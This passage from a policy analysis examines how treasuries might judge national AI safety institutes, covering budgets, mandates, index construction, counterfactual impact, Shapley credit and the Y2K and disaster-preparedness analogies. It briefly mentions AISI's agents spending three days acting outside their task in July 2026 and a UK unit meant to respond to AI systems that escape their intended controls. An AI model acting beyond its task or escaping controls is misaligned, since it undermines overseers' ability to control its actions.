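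AI testers are more like the patent examiners, because their likely future employers are the companies whose products they judge. But they resemble the lawyers in one way, because AI companies also hire people specifically to attack their models. The research is therefore a reason to watch for leniency, but not to assume it.

Governments can also go too far in guarding against company ties. If the Washington Post was right about Burns, the White House rejected a director because of experience that few other candidates had. A rule against such experience would have kept Irving out of AISI.

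Separating the two effects would require data from before and after each departure. An auditor could check whether testers had reported fewer or milder faults in their future employer's models than colleagues who tested the same models. After the departure, the auditor could check whether the company fixed reported faults faster and whether the institute got worse at finding them. If ten such testers left each year, spread evenly over five companies, each company would hire only two, so institutes would probably have to pool several years of results.

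Britain already collects some information on where civil servants go when they leave. Its Business Appointment Rules govern the jobs they may take afterwards. In September 2026 the Civil Service Commission published its first audit of how departments apply these rules below the most senior levels, and in November it published a review of the rules for senior officials. AISI could publish yearly totals from the same process, such as "25 left, 10 for AI companies", without naming anyone.

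### Experts whom nobody consults

An institute may keep all its best people and still have no effect. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, CAISI had apparently tested the model days earlier, and Fall had reportedly received a briefing on its abilities. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concludes that the evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among the president's advisers and several business leaders.

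Expertise is an input that shows what an institute could do. CAISI had staff who could assess the model, but retaining all of them would not have made anyone listen to them. Expertise also does not guarantee good work. AISI had more than 100 technical staff in July, when its agents spent three days acting outside their task.

Staff figures are more useful for explaining changes in other indicators. If an institute's confirmed repairs halved a year after its most experienced testers left, a treasury would have reason to look at pay and contracts before concluding that AI models had become safer.

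## Comparing national institutes by budget, mandate and output

Treasuries often judge an agency by comparing it with foreign agencies that do similar work. AI safety institutes are hard to judge this way because they differ greatly in size, legal power and what their governments want from them. Much of the comparative data is also old. Most of it comes from CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a comparison Alex Petropoulos made in September 2024 for the think tank, then called ICFG. Araujo and colleagues took the information in their table from it, except the entry for Canada, so agreement between the two does not independently confirm the data.

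### Mandates and legal powers

In the table below, the rows for the UK, US and EU describe the position in late 2026. The rows for Japan, Singapore, France and Canada are based mainly on the two comparisons from 2024, which had no entries for South Korea or India. A dash means that neither comparison gives the information, though the government may have published it elsewhere.

| Jurisdiction | Start | Place in government | Mandate | Power to compel companies |
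| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK | November 2023 (as a taskforce, April 2023) | Cabinet Office, since July 2026 | Testing, research, advice to governments | None |
| US | November 2023 | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Testing, standards, contact with industry | None |
| EU | May 2024 | European Commission | Enforcing the AI Act, codes of practice, evaluations | Yes, with fines |
| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Evaluations and standards | None |
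| Singapore | June 2022 (as an AI safety institute, May 2024) | Digital Trust Centre, under the communications regulator | Testing, safer model design, labelling of AI content | — |
| France | July 2024 | Two national research and measurement bodies, Inria and LNE | New evaluations and the facilities to run them | — |
| Canada | November 2024 | Industry department | Evaluations and research | — |
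| South Korea | November 2024 | ETRI, a state-funded research institute | Evaluations and research | — |
| India | January 2025 (announced) | Network of research bodies under the IT ministry | Research on AI safety | — |

France has also changed its arrangements since the comparisons appeared. In January 2025 it created INESIA, a national institute that coordinates existing bodies, including Inria and LNE.

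Even the institutes' starting dates are debatable. CFG dated each institute from the appointment of its leader, which puts the American one in February 2024, three months after its announcement. CFG then criticised the EU's AI Office for still having no chief scientist or head of its AI safety unit more than 104 days after its launch. The American institute had hired Paul Christiano to lead its safety work within 74 days, and the British taskforce had published a progress report within 81.

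CFG concluded that the AI Office was not really an AI safety institute, and suggested leaving its safety research to a new body. Araujo and colleagues were more inclusive, pointing out that the office has a unit devoted to AI safety, evaluates general-purpose models and represents the EU at meetings of the institutes. The slow hiring is a fair criticism of that unit, but a poor measure of the whole office, which also had to implement a large new law. It would make more sense to compare AISI with the unit than with the office.

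Analysts can also disagree about what an institute does. CFG assigned Japan's institute one role, research and development, but also described it as working on standards and international coordination. Araujo and colleagues listed its functions as evaluations and standards. An index that gave a point for each function would give Japan one, two or three points, depending on which list the scorer used.

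Mandates also matter when judging an institute after something goes wrong. In a Commons exchange in May 2026, recorded by Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds said AISI's pre-release testing had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. She asked whether it was time to review Britain's voluntary approach. Her challenge to the policy is reasonable, but the case is a weak basis for scoring AISI, because AISI has no power to block a release and Ofcom enforces the law on illegal images online.

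Britain still relies on asking companies to cooperate. When Burnham set out his principles for AI in November 2026, the Prime Minister's Office said he had "asked" companies to be transparent and was offering them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

### Britain's £66 million and £240 million

In June 2026, the AI Security Institute's website listed its funding as £66 million per financial year, which was the previous year's figure. The settlement for the four years from April 2026 is £240 million. In its research spending plans, DSIT (2025) lists £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the next four years.

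Funding falls by 9% in cash terms, although DSIT described the money as enough to "maintain current operations". If prices rose by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029–30 would buy what about £55 million bought in 2025–26, a real-terms cut of 16%.

These figures are planned spending. DSIT said readers should treat them as a guide, because it might move money between years or away from underperforming programmes. The government has since broken up the department, so readers will have to look in the Cabinet Office's accounts for AISI's actual spending in 2026–27.

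The settlement is no longer the whole budget either. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI in October. Its effect on the annual budget depends on how many years it has to last:

| Period covered by the £120 million | AISI's budget in each of those years |
| --- | --- |
| One year | £180 million |
| Three years | £100 million |
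| Four years | £90 million |

Other money in the same Budget is easy to confuse with AISI's. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems that escape their intended controls. This item is separate from AISI's funding, although the work sounds similar. The Prime Minister's Office later referred to another £500 million for testing frontier AI, strengthening cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. AISI's share of that is about a quarter, so a foreign official who recorded the full £500 million as spending on AI testing would greatly overstate it.

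### Budgets, staff and outputs

| Jurisdiction | Budget as announced | Per year | Staff | Main outputs or activities | Source and date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK | £240 million over four years, plus £120 million | £60 million before the extra money | Over 100 technical | More than 30 models tested, Inspect, Frontier AI Trends Report | DSIT (2025), DSIT (2026), HM Treasury (2026) |
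| US | About $15 million for 2026 | $15 million | About a dozen in 2024 | More than 40 evaluations, reports on Chinese models | Institute for Progress and NIST (2026), Araujo and colleagues (2024) |
| EU | €46.5 million to set up | — | — | Codes of practice | CFG (2024) |
| Japan | "Unclear" | — | — | Work on how to design evaluations | CFG (2024) |
| Singapore | S$50 million ($37 million) to set up | — | — | Adversarial testing of a frontier model | CFG (2024) |
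| France | "Unclear" | — | — | Recurring evaluation campaign | CFG (2024) |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years | C$10 million | — | No public updates by October 2024 | Araujo and colleagues (2024) |
| South Korea | — | — | — | — | |
| India | — | — | — | — | |

Anyone who ranked the institutes by the second column would make several mistakes.

Some of the amounts cover several years. Canada's C$50 million is spread over five years, and C$10 million a year is less than the US$10 million that the American institute received for 2024–25. The EU's and Singapore's amounts are set-up grants and can't be converted into annual budgets. Singapore's grant dates from 2022, two years before the Digital Trust Centre became the country's AI safety institute, and CFG did not know how much of it was left.

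Both 2024 tables also give a misleading figure for Britain, £100 million until 2030. Spread over seven years, that is about £14 million a year, less than a quarter of AISI's real budget. According to CFG's text, the initial investment was over £100 million, and the government separately promised to keep AISI's annual funding at its 2024–25 level until 2030. CFG's table combined the two commitments, and Araujo and colleagues repeated the figure.

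### Converting money into capacity

Comparing the annual amounts requires a common currency. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted AISI's extra £120 million to $161 million in October 2026, a rate of about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, AISI's £60 million is about $80 million, a little over five times CAISI's budget for 2026.

Market exchange rates do not show how much a budget can buy in each country. Economists usually adjust for this with purchasing power parity, which compares the cost of similar goods and services. But the standard figures cover a whole economy, and an institute mostly buys specialists' time. CAISI's $15 million would pay for about 43 technical employees, based on the Institute for Progress's estimate of their cost. If we assume that a British specialist costs £150,000, AISI's £60 million would pay for 400. AISI could then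 afford over nine times as many specialists as CAISI, though its budget is only about five times as large at market exchange rates.

Cloud companies charge roughly similar prices around the world, so a fair comparison would convert each institute's computing bill at the market exchange rate and use local wages to convert only its wage bill. This requires a breakdown of spending, which headline budgets do not provide.

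An institute's budget can leave out some of the computing it uses. AISI has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, but other researchers use them too, so counting their full value would greatly overstate AISI's resources. Leaving them out could also be misleading. If the machines last five years, each year's capacity is worth about £300 million. Using 5% of that capacity would be worth £15 million a year to AISI, a quarter of its cash budget, while using 0.5% would be worth £1.5 million. AISI could resolve this by publishing how many hours of computing it uses.

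OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to AISI's Alignment Project, according to the UK government's press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That money pays for research AISI wants, but AISI cannot spend it on testing models. Adding the whole £27 million fund to AISI's budget in a table would also count AISI's own contribution twice. Company money should also have its own column because readers may want to know how much support an institute receives from the companies it tests.

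In-kind support from companies is even harder to value. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered up to £200 million in credits for using their models to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from AISI and has £100 million in government funding. Counting the credits at the price customers pay would bring the lab's reported support to as much as £300 million, although providing them may cost the companies much less.

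Staff on loan create a similar gap. Suppose an institute pays 40 people and an intelligence agency lends it 20 more. If salaries are the only cost and everyone earns about the same, the institute's budget understates the real cost of each test by a third. An understatement is especially likely under the French arrangement, because Inria and LNE had their own staff before the government asked them to evaluate AI. CAISI can also draw on experts from elsewhere in government for its classified tests, and their salaries may not appear in its budget.

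A comparison of the AI Office with AISI should count only the Office's spending on evaluating models and researching their risks, because most research institutes do not have to answer companies' legal questions or investigate whether companies are complying with the law.

### How an index produces a ranking

Some analysts would like to combine these measures into one score for each institute. The usual guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, which the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2008. It recommends first defining clearly what the index should measure. This step is already difficult for institutes, because "good performance" could mean protecting the public, informing ministers or helping domestic companies export.

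To build an index, the analyst converts each measure to a common scale such as 0 to 1 (normalisation), weights the results by importance and adds them up. For example, an index might score days of access before release out of 30 and the number of outside organisations using an institute's tools out of 50.

| Institute | Days of access | Access score | Outside users | Tools score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
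| A | 27 | 0.9 | 15 | 0.3 |
| B | 15 | 0.5 | 40 | 0.8 |

The ranking now depends on the weights:

| Weight on access | Weight on tools | A's total | B's total | Ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.65 | B |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.66 | 0.62 | A |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.59 | A |

The top-ranked institute changes when access has about 56% of the weight. No fact about the institutes determines whether access should get 50% or 60%, so whoever sets the weights also decides which institute ranks first. Equal weights are also a judgment, because they assume that access and tools matter equally.

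The scale can also decide the result. Many indices give 1 to the best institute on each measure and 0 to the worst, instead of using fixed limits of 30 days and 50 users. If the index covered only A and B and weighted the measures equally, they would tie at 0.50. Adding a third institute could break the tie in either direction, even if A and B did exactly the same work as before. If the third institute had no early access and 20 outside users, B would lead A by 0.78 to 0.50. If it had 20 days of early access and 100 outside users, A would lead B by 0.50 to 0.15.

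Adding scores lets a high one offset a low one, as with the grid of access terms. Some indices instead raise each score to the power of its weight and multiply the results, which penalises a very low score more heavily. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, A ranks higher under addition, but B ranks higher under multiplication, by 0.60 to 0.58.

The handbook tells analysts to rerun an index with other weights and methods and report how much the ranking changes. If every weight on access between 0 and 1 were equally likely, B would rank first 56% of the time when the weighted scores are added. A headline saying that B beat A would hide how close this is to an even split.

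The analyst must also decide how to handle missing data. Suppose a third institute scores 0.9 on access but publishes nothing about its tools. With equal weights, it would score 0.45 if the blank were treated as zero, 0.9 if it were ignored, and 0.73 if it were filled with the average of A's and B's scores for tools. Treating blanks as zero encourages disclosure but penalises institutes whose governments forbid it. Ignoring blanks lets an institute raise its score by hiding bad results.

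Judgements about governance add another source of error. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six ways of governing AI, including the British institute, on six qualities such as accountability and resilience. It uses four grades, from "strong" to "failing", based on stated criteria and evidence. Rost did the grading alone and acknowledged that another analyst could reasonably reach different conclusions in borderline cases. Anyone putting such grades in an index would also have to convert them to numbers, and so decide whether moving from "failing" to "strained" counts as much as moving from "adequate" to "strong".

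Rost regards all six qualities as necessary for legitimate authority, so strength in one does not make up for weakness in another, and a total score would hide the weakness. Larger projects such as V-Dem, which measures democracy around the world, use many expert raters and estimate how much they disagree. A handful of raters working from the same documents could do this for the institutes fairly cheaply, and their disagreements would show which parts of the evidence were weakest.

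### Specialisation within the international network

Most of the institutes in the table belong to an international network, which grew out of an agreement at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. CFG noted that Australia, Germany and Italy had also joined the agreement. Its members agreed to promote safe, secure and trustworthy AI, but each government could decide what that meant and how its institute should work.

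In 2024 CFG found that the institutes had chosen different work. Singapore was working on ways to show where AI had generated content, the American institute was researching how to detect deepfakes, and France was planning shared facilities for evaluations. A network of institutes can benefit from such differences. Suppose ten institutes need a simulated computer network for hacking tests, which costs £5 million to build. If one builds it and lends it to the others, together they spend £5 million instead of £50 million. The nine that borrowed would score lower on an index that gave points for building test facilities, even though sharing had saved the public £45 million.

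Britain may soon encourage more sharing between institutes. In his November statement, Burnham said he was opening up AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries. If they accept, AISI's budget will pay for some of the work their institutes report, which will make those institutes look unusually cheap.

An institute can also use specialisation to excuse gaps in its testing. The network did not begin with a fixed division of labour, so outsiders cannot tell whether an institute leaves out biology because a partner covers it or because it failed to hire biologists. An institute that borrows tests still needs people who can judge their quality. It also depends on its partner, and the White House's request in September 2026 showed how quickly an ally can disrupt another country's testing. If the members published who was responsible for which tests, an evaluator could check whether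 a gap was planned.

Rankings are therefore most misleading when they add up different functions, but a comparison within one function can be fair. Measurement laboratories routinely check one another by testing the same sample, and institutes could do the same with a model that anyone can download. An independent body could plant ten faults in a copy, give every participating institute two weeks, and count how many each one found. If one institute found eight and another five, the difference would be some evidence of the quality of their testing, whatever their budgets. The result would apply only to that kind of fault, and the body would need new faults for each test.

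The AI Office's enforcement work resembles that of regulators more than that of the institutes. Rost compared the EU's AI Act with American regulation of medical devices and rated the American system "strong" on accountability, partly because the regulator can issue recalls and withdraw a product's authorisation. AISI would lose points on that test however well it did its job, because Parliament has not given it any such power.

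### Using the table to ask questions

A treasury can learn more from the gaps and extreme values in a table than from a ranking. For example, CFG described Japan's budget as "unclear" in 2024. Officials could ask the Japanese government for the figure, and for a breakdown into staff and computing, before drawing any conclusion from the gap.

Britain's budget is over five times CAISI's. British ministers may have decided to spend more, but the two budgets also cover different work. President Trump's order of June 2026 gave the development of classified cyber tests to other agencies. CAISI's budget would not include their spending on those tests, so the American government could be spending far more on testing than CAISI's $15 million suggests. A fair comparison would add up spending on the relevant work by every agency in both countries, including Britain's National Agentic Security Unit.

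Comparing an institute with its own past avoids many of these problems, because the currency stays the same and the mandate usually changes less. If AISI's extra £120 million covers four years, its annual budget will rise by half. Officials could record its coverage, lead times and confirmed repairs before most of the money arrives, then check two years later which had improved. More tests alone would be poor value if companies were still releasing their most capable models before AISI had seen them.

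## Why prevented harm is hard to see and to credit

Even if AISI's extra money buys earlier tests and more confirmed repairs, a treasury will still want to know how much harm they prevented. The quantity it wants is:

Impact = E(harm without the institute) − E(harm with the institute)

E stands for expected value, the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by likelihood. Suppose a serious AI-assisted attack costs £1 billion and, without an institute, such attacks would happen 0.2 times a year. The expected harm is £200 million a year. If the institute halves the rate, expected harm falls to £100 million a year, so the institute's impact is £100 million a year. Harm caused by the institute itself counts in the second term, so AISI's July 2026 incident would have reduced its impact if the agents had damaged anything.

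Nobody can observe either term. At these rates, the chance of a year with no attack is 82% without the institute and 90% with it, so most years would look the same in both cases.

### Rare events

One way to look for an effect is to wait and see whether attacks become less frequent. If attacks happen independently at a steady rate of λ a year, the chance of having none in t years is e^(−λt), from the Poisson distribution.

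To reject the old rate of 0.2 at the usual 5% level, an evaluator needs a record that would occur no more than 5% of the time at that rate. A clean record must last about 15 years to meet this standard, since e^(−0.2t) = 0.05 gives t = ln(20) ÷ 0.2. But if the institute has halved the rate to 0.1, the chance of 15 clean years is only e^(−0.1 × 15), or 22%, so a successful institute would fail this test 78% of the time.

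The last column of this table shows how confident someone should be that the institute halved the rate, if they first thought it equally likely that the institute had halved the rate or had no effect on it.

| Years without an attack | Chance at the old rate | Chance at half the rate | Confidence that the rate halved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 55% | 74% | 57% |
| 5 | 37% | 61% | 62% |
| 10 | 14% | 37% | 73% |
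| 15 | 5% | 22% | 82% |

AISI is three years old, so on these assumptions a record of no attacks would be only weak evidence of improvement. An evaluator who wanted an 80% chance of detecting the improvement would have to wait about 97 years. By then the old rate would have produced about 19 attacks, and the evaluator could reject that rate if 12 or fewer had occurred.

The calculation also assumes that the evaluator knows the old rate. If there was one attack in the five years before the institute opened, a standard 95% interval for the rate runs from about one attack in 200 years to slightly more than one a year.

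A steady rate is also unrealistic because AI changes so quickly. Suppose more capable models would have doubled the rate from 0.2 to 0.4, but the institute halved it. The recorded rate would stay at 0.2, and a before-and-after comparison would show no effect. Waiting longer doesn't solve this, because the later years involve different models and attackers, and probably a different institute.

The worst harms are the hardest to learn about. An attack that costs £20 billion and happens once a century on average adds £200 million a year to expected harm, as much as all the smaller attacks in the example combined. Yet even if nobody tried to prevent it, there would be an 86% chance of going 15 years without one.

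### When several safeguards would have worked

Companies, private evaluators, regulators and the police all work on the same risks as the institutes. In the earlier example of a fault that put a hospital at risk, with an expected loss of £5 million, the institute and the company's own testers might both find the fault before release, and either report alone would be enough to get it fixed.

Lawyers often ask whether a result would have happened "but for" a given act. The institute and the company's testers would each have found the fault without the other, so the but-for test gives neither of them credit, although together they prevented a £5 million loss.

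Philosophers and computer scientists know this problem well. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) models a forest fire in which lightning and an arsonist's match were each enough to start the fire, so the forest would have burned even without the arsonist.

The opposite problem arises when each party is necessary. If only the institute can find the fault and only the company can repair it, the but-for test credits each with the full £5 million, and the two claims add up to twice the harm prevented.

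The Shapley value, from the branch of mathematics that studies cooperation, avoids both problems. It imagines the parties arriving one at a time, records what each adds on arrival, and averages the results over every possible order. When either report would have been enough, there are two orders:

| Order of arrival | Added by the institute | Added by the company's testers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Institute, then company | £5 million | £0 |
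| Company, then institute | £0 | £5 million |
| Average | £2.5 million | £2.5 million |

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, applies the same reasoning to Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus independently at about the same time. Each gets zero credit under the but-for test and half under the Shapley value.

The split is equal only if the parties are interchangeable. Suppose instead that the institute has a 70% chance of finding the fault, the company's testers have a 60% chance, and their searches are independent. Together they have an 88% chance of finding it (1 − 0.3 × 0.4), which is worth £4.4 million.

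| Method | Institute | Company's testers | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| But-for test | £1.4 million | £0.9 million | £2.3 million |
| Shapley value | £2.45 million | £1.95 million | £4.4 million |

The Shapley value is the only division of credit that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, equivalent parties get equal shares, the order in which parties act does not matter, and a party that never adds anything gets nothing. These conditions sound fair, but the third is debatable because an institute that finds a fault in March may feel it deserves more credit than a company that would have found it in May.

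The method also needs more information than the but-for test. With five parties there are 32 possible combinations, and the evaluator must estimate how much harm each combination would have prevented, although only one of them existed.

The result also depends on who counts as a party. If AISI, CAISI and the company would each have found the fault, each gets a third of the credit, so the two institutes together get two-thirds. If the evaluator treats the institutes as one body, their joint share falls to half. In one of Sempere's examples, a charity sends reminders that raise vaccination rates in an Indian state. The charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one party, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that are all necessary.

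Halpern describes an alternative called the degree of responsibility, which is 1 ÷ (N + 1). N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the result depended on the party being scored. If either of two safeguards would have worked alone, N is 1 and each gets a half. But the scores need not add up to 1. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, each of the six winning voters has a responsibility of 1. The scores also may not reflect how much each party did. Chockler and Halpern, who proposed the measure, give an example in *Responsibility and blame* in which one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch, another dumps 100, and both can get a half.

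A treasury deciding whether to close an institute should still start with the but-for figure, because it measures what would be lost by closing it. The Shapley value is more useful for dividing credit or deciding what several bodies should do together. If the institute and the company each stopped looking because the other would find the fault, nobody would find it.

Sempere, an avowed enthusiast for the Shapley value, gives an example in which the but-for test also leads people to choose the wrong project. Two donors can either jointly fund a project worth 15 units or each fund a separate project worth 10. Under the test, each donor could claim all 15 units for the joint project, so both would choose it, although the separate projects would have produced 20 in total. Two institutes could make the same mistake by jointly testing a prominent model when each could have tested a different one.

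### Better detection and displaced misuse

Counting harmful incidents can make a successful institute look like a failure. Suppose criminals misuse AI models 100 times a year, and companies and police notice 20% of the cases. An institute then helps cut misuse to 50 cases a year, and its monitoring tools raise the share noticed to 60%. The official count rises from 20 to 30 even though actual misuse has halved.

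This makes it hard to interpret the sharp rise in reported AI-assisted attacks that Burnham cited in November 2026. Attackers were probably using AI more, but victims may also have become better at recognising it, or readier to report it. Nobody can tell how much each of these contributed without an estimate of how many attacks went unnoticed before and during the rise.

Displacement has the opposite effect and makes an institute's impact look larger than it is. Suppose a repair stops 100 people who would each have successfully misused a tested model once. Forty give up, and the other 60 switch to an open-weight model the institute has not tested, where half of them succeed. The repair has prevented 70 misuses, but the institute would record 100.

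Attackers may not even need to look for another model if they can wait. In July 2026, AISI found that the best open models trailed closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, which suggests that some repairs only delay misuse. The delay still helps if defenders use it. A hospital that needs three months to replace a vulnerable system would have time to finish before an equally capable open model appeared.

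Benefits can also spread to models an institute has not tested. If the institute publishes an attack method and a company it has never worked with fixes the weakness that the attack exploits, the improvement will not appear in records that cover only tested models.

### Disaster preparedness in American counties

Researchers can sometimes estimate prevented harm despite these obstacles. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) combined county records of federal disaster spending, natural disaster damage and votes in the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It separated spending on preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning, from spending on relief, such as payments to farmers who lost crops.

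A study of disaster preparedness funding compared each county with itself over time, after removing changes that affected the whole country, so that counties always prone to flooding would not distort the results. Counties hit by a disaster also tended to get more preparedness money and then to have less damage simply because very bad years are unusual, which could inflate the estimated benefit of preparedness. Allowing for past damage and relief spending reduced that estimate by about a fifth, but it remained statistically significant.

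Healy and Malhotra found that spending 1% more on preparedness over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. The extra spending was about $6.7 million and the avoided damage was about $49 million, or $7.37 per dollar spent. Including benefits in later years, after allowing for interest and for flood defences wearing out, raised the estimate to about $15 per dollar.

Given the study's margin of error, the benefit within one cycle could plausibly have been anywhere from about $1.60 to $13 per dollar spent. The study's estimate is also an average, so if officials had already chosen the most urgent projects, the next dollar would have prevented less damage.

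From 1985 to 2004, the U.S. federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on disaster preparedness. Raising relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no significant effect on the vote.

Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, but not preparedness or collective relief such as clearing debris. They list the invisibility of prevented damage as one possible reason voters ignored preparedness. However, anyone could see the results of collective relief, so their evidence better supports the explanation that voters reward only direct payments. An AI safety institute might therefore remain unpopular with voters even if it could demonstrate its impact,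 because it does not pay individuals directly.

The study could detect prevented damage because it covered thousands of counties, and 95% of its observations included at least one damaging event. AI safety institutes have no such comparison because a repair to a frontier model reaches every user at once, leaving no group of users with the old version.

### The year 2000 computer fault

For decades, programmers saved storage space by recording years with two digits, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs before the date changed, and very little went wrong. People have disagreed ever since about whether the repairs were the reason.

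The date change at the start of 2000 would have passed quietly whether the Y2K preparations had worked or the threat had been imaginary. John Koskinen, who coordinated the White House's preparations, nevertheless argued in an interview published as *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000) that the quiet date change showed the work had succeeded.

*The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004) argues that most of the money spent on Y2K repairs was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing, yet neither had serious trouble. Consultants had expected about 35% of failures to occur during 1999, as companies began using dates in 2000. There were no reports of critical systems failing that year, so Quiggin thought it reasonable to expect no critical failures in 2000 either. He would have repaired a few essential systems in advance and fixed the rest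 only if they failed, as many small businesses apparently did.

He also explains why few officials proposed the cheaper approach. Anyone who recommended it risked blame for every later failure, while those who overspent could attribute a quiet New Year to their own work. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, and the only official account of the results was a 17-page report that did not compare costs and benefits.

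*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, is the main official defence of Y2K spending. The committee judged the estimated $100 billion of American spending necessary. It suggested that countries that started late had used tools and lessons from early starters, and that multinational companies had repaired their systems in many of the late-starting countries. It also doubted that the record was complete, because nobody gained by reporting a failure. Thirty-two countries reported no incidents to an international monitoring centre, although reliable news services had reported many there.

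Better evidence comes from tests run before the date change. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes how, in mid-1998, a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers forward to 1 January 2000, and the reactor shut down. When Chrysler tried the same thing at a car plant, the security system failed and nobody could get in or out. Thomas led Deloitte's consulting work on the problem, so he has a reason to defend that work, but he admits that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat.

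Those tests came unusually close to observing a counterfactual, because they showed what an unrepaired system would do. They do not show that repairing every system in advance was cheaper than waiting for some to fail. In some cases, though, waiting would have been harmful. Thomas reports that software used in nine British hospitals began miscalculating women's ages in January 2000, so more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from Down's syndrome tests. Staff noticed only when a health visitor saw an unusual number of affected babies.

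Italy is also a weaker example of doing nothing than Quiggin suggests. According to figures Thomas quotes, it spent $2.5 billion in 1999 alone, or $97 per telephone line (a rough proxy for the number of computers), compared with $195 in the United States. If Italy spent half as much per line and had similar results, some American spending was probably unnecessary, but this is little evidence of what would have happened if nobody had prepared.

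### Whether to pay for a benefit nobody can see

A sceptical treasury official could apply the same argument to AI safety institutes. An institute can present a quiet year as proof that it works, and an attack as proof that it needs more money. A quiet year is not evidence that the institute works if no outcome could count as evidence that it doesn't. Other agencies competing for the money can show what they achieved, while even a useless agency could claim to have prevented something. On this view, an institute should not get a larger budget unless it can say what results would show that it isn't working.

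But a treasury that applied this rule consistently would stop paying for most prevention. Fire inspectors cannot identify the buildings that would have burned without their inspections, and a flood barrier may stand for decades before anyone needs it. The rule would favour relief over preparedness, as American voters did, even when preparedness was the better investment.

This is a good reply to the general rule, but it does not show that any particular institute has prevented harm, because years without serious harm can also follow prevention that does nothing. Healy and Malhotra's evidence supports flood control because they measured its effects, and nobody has produced a comparable estimate for testing AI models.

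Evidence can count against a claimed benefit even when the benefit is unseen. If the Swedish reactor had kept running when its clock moved forward, that would have been evidence against the need for repairs there. An institute's claim to have prevented harm also includes parts that could be false, such as that the company did not already know about a fault, or that its repair works. An institute that lets outsiders check those parts and publishes the failures has a better case for funding than one that relies on the absence of disasters, although secrecy will limit what it can show.

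Quiggin wanted governments to keep prevention programmes but evaluate them afterwards. He also wanted them to officially appoint a sceptic, like the devil's advocate who once argued against candidates for sainthood in the Catholic Church. At an AI safety institute, the sceptic could argue each year that the companies would have found and fixed the same faults without the institute.

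## Methods for crediting an agency with reduced risk

To show that it reduced risk, an institute needs evidence that companies would not have fixed the same faults anyway. Evaluators in other fields often have to judge programmes whose effects they cannot measure directly. Each of their methods can provide part of this evidence, and some suit AI safety institutes much better than others.

### Contribution analysis

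When an experiment is impractical, *Contribution analysis* (Mayne, 2008) recommends checking the explanation of how a programme is thought to have produced its results, while considering other influences. Mayne developed the method for claims that a programme was one of several causes of a result.

The Treasury's guidance, *Magenta Book Annex A analytical methods for use within an evaluation*, sets four conditions for crediting an agency with a result. The causal story must be plausible, and at least some of the key people involved must agree with it. The agency must have acted as described. The expected results must have followed at each step. The evaluator must have examined other influences and ruled them out or recognised their contribution.

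According to the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, AISI's test findings lead to stronger safeguards and better-informed release decisions. AISI's 2025 work on OpenAI's biological safeguards is a good case for trying the method, because OpenAI described both the repairs and its other testing.

| Link | Evidence | Rival explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AISI found real faults | OpenAI triaged more than a dozen detailed reports | Some faults may have been out of reach for real attackers |
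| OpenAI repaired them | It fixed settings that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation | Its own staff may already have been working on the same settings |
| The safeguards became stronger | AISI judged them substantially stronger | OpenAI did over 5,000 hours of other testing |
| Fewer people got dangerous help | None published | Attackers may have used other models, or there may have been none |

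The evidence for the first three links in the chain is strong enough to support the claim that AISI helped strengthen OpenAI's safeguards. The evidence for the next link is too weak for the analysis to support a claim about biological attacks.

Mayne also asked whether the effort was in proportion to the expected result (BetterEvaluation, *Remembering John Mayne*). Roughly weekly meetings over several months could plausibly improve one company's safeguards, but they could hardly explain a worldwide fall in biological risk, even if someone measured such a fall.

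The method does not produce a number. Mayne argues in *Assessing the relative importance of causal factors* that there is probably no quantitative answer to how much each cause mattered. An evaluator has to choose how to judge importance, such as by money spent or by the influence participants perceived. AISI might rank low by hours of testing but high by the difficulty of the faults it found.

The quality of contribution analyses is also uneven. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group describes practice so varied that people commissioning one may not know what to expect. Specialists met in 2025 to write guidance on this. An institute that wrote its own causal story and chose the rival explanations to test it against could easily produce a flattering result, so someone else should choose them.

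### Process tracing

Process tracing examines a single case in more detail. The evaluator works out what evidence should exist if a claim is true, and what should exist if a rival is true, then goes looking for both. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts the evidence into four tests:

| Test | If the claim passes | If the claim fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straw in the wind | Slightly more likely | Slightly less likely |
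| Hoop | Still possible, but unproven | Eliminated |
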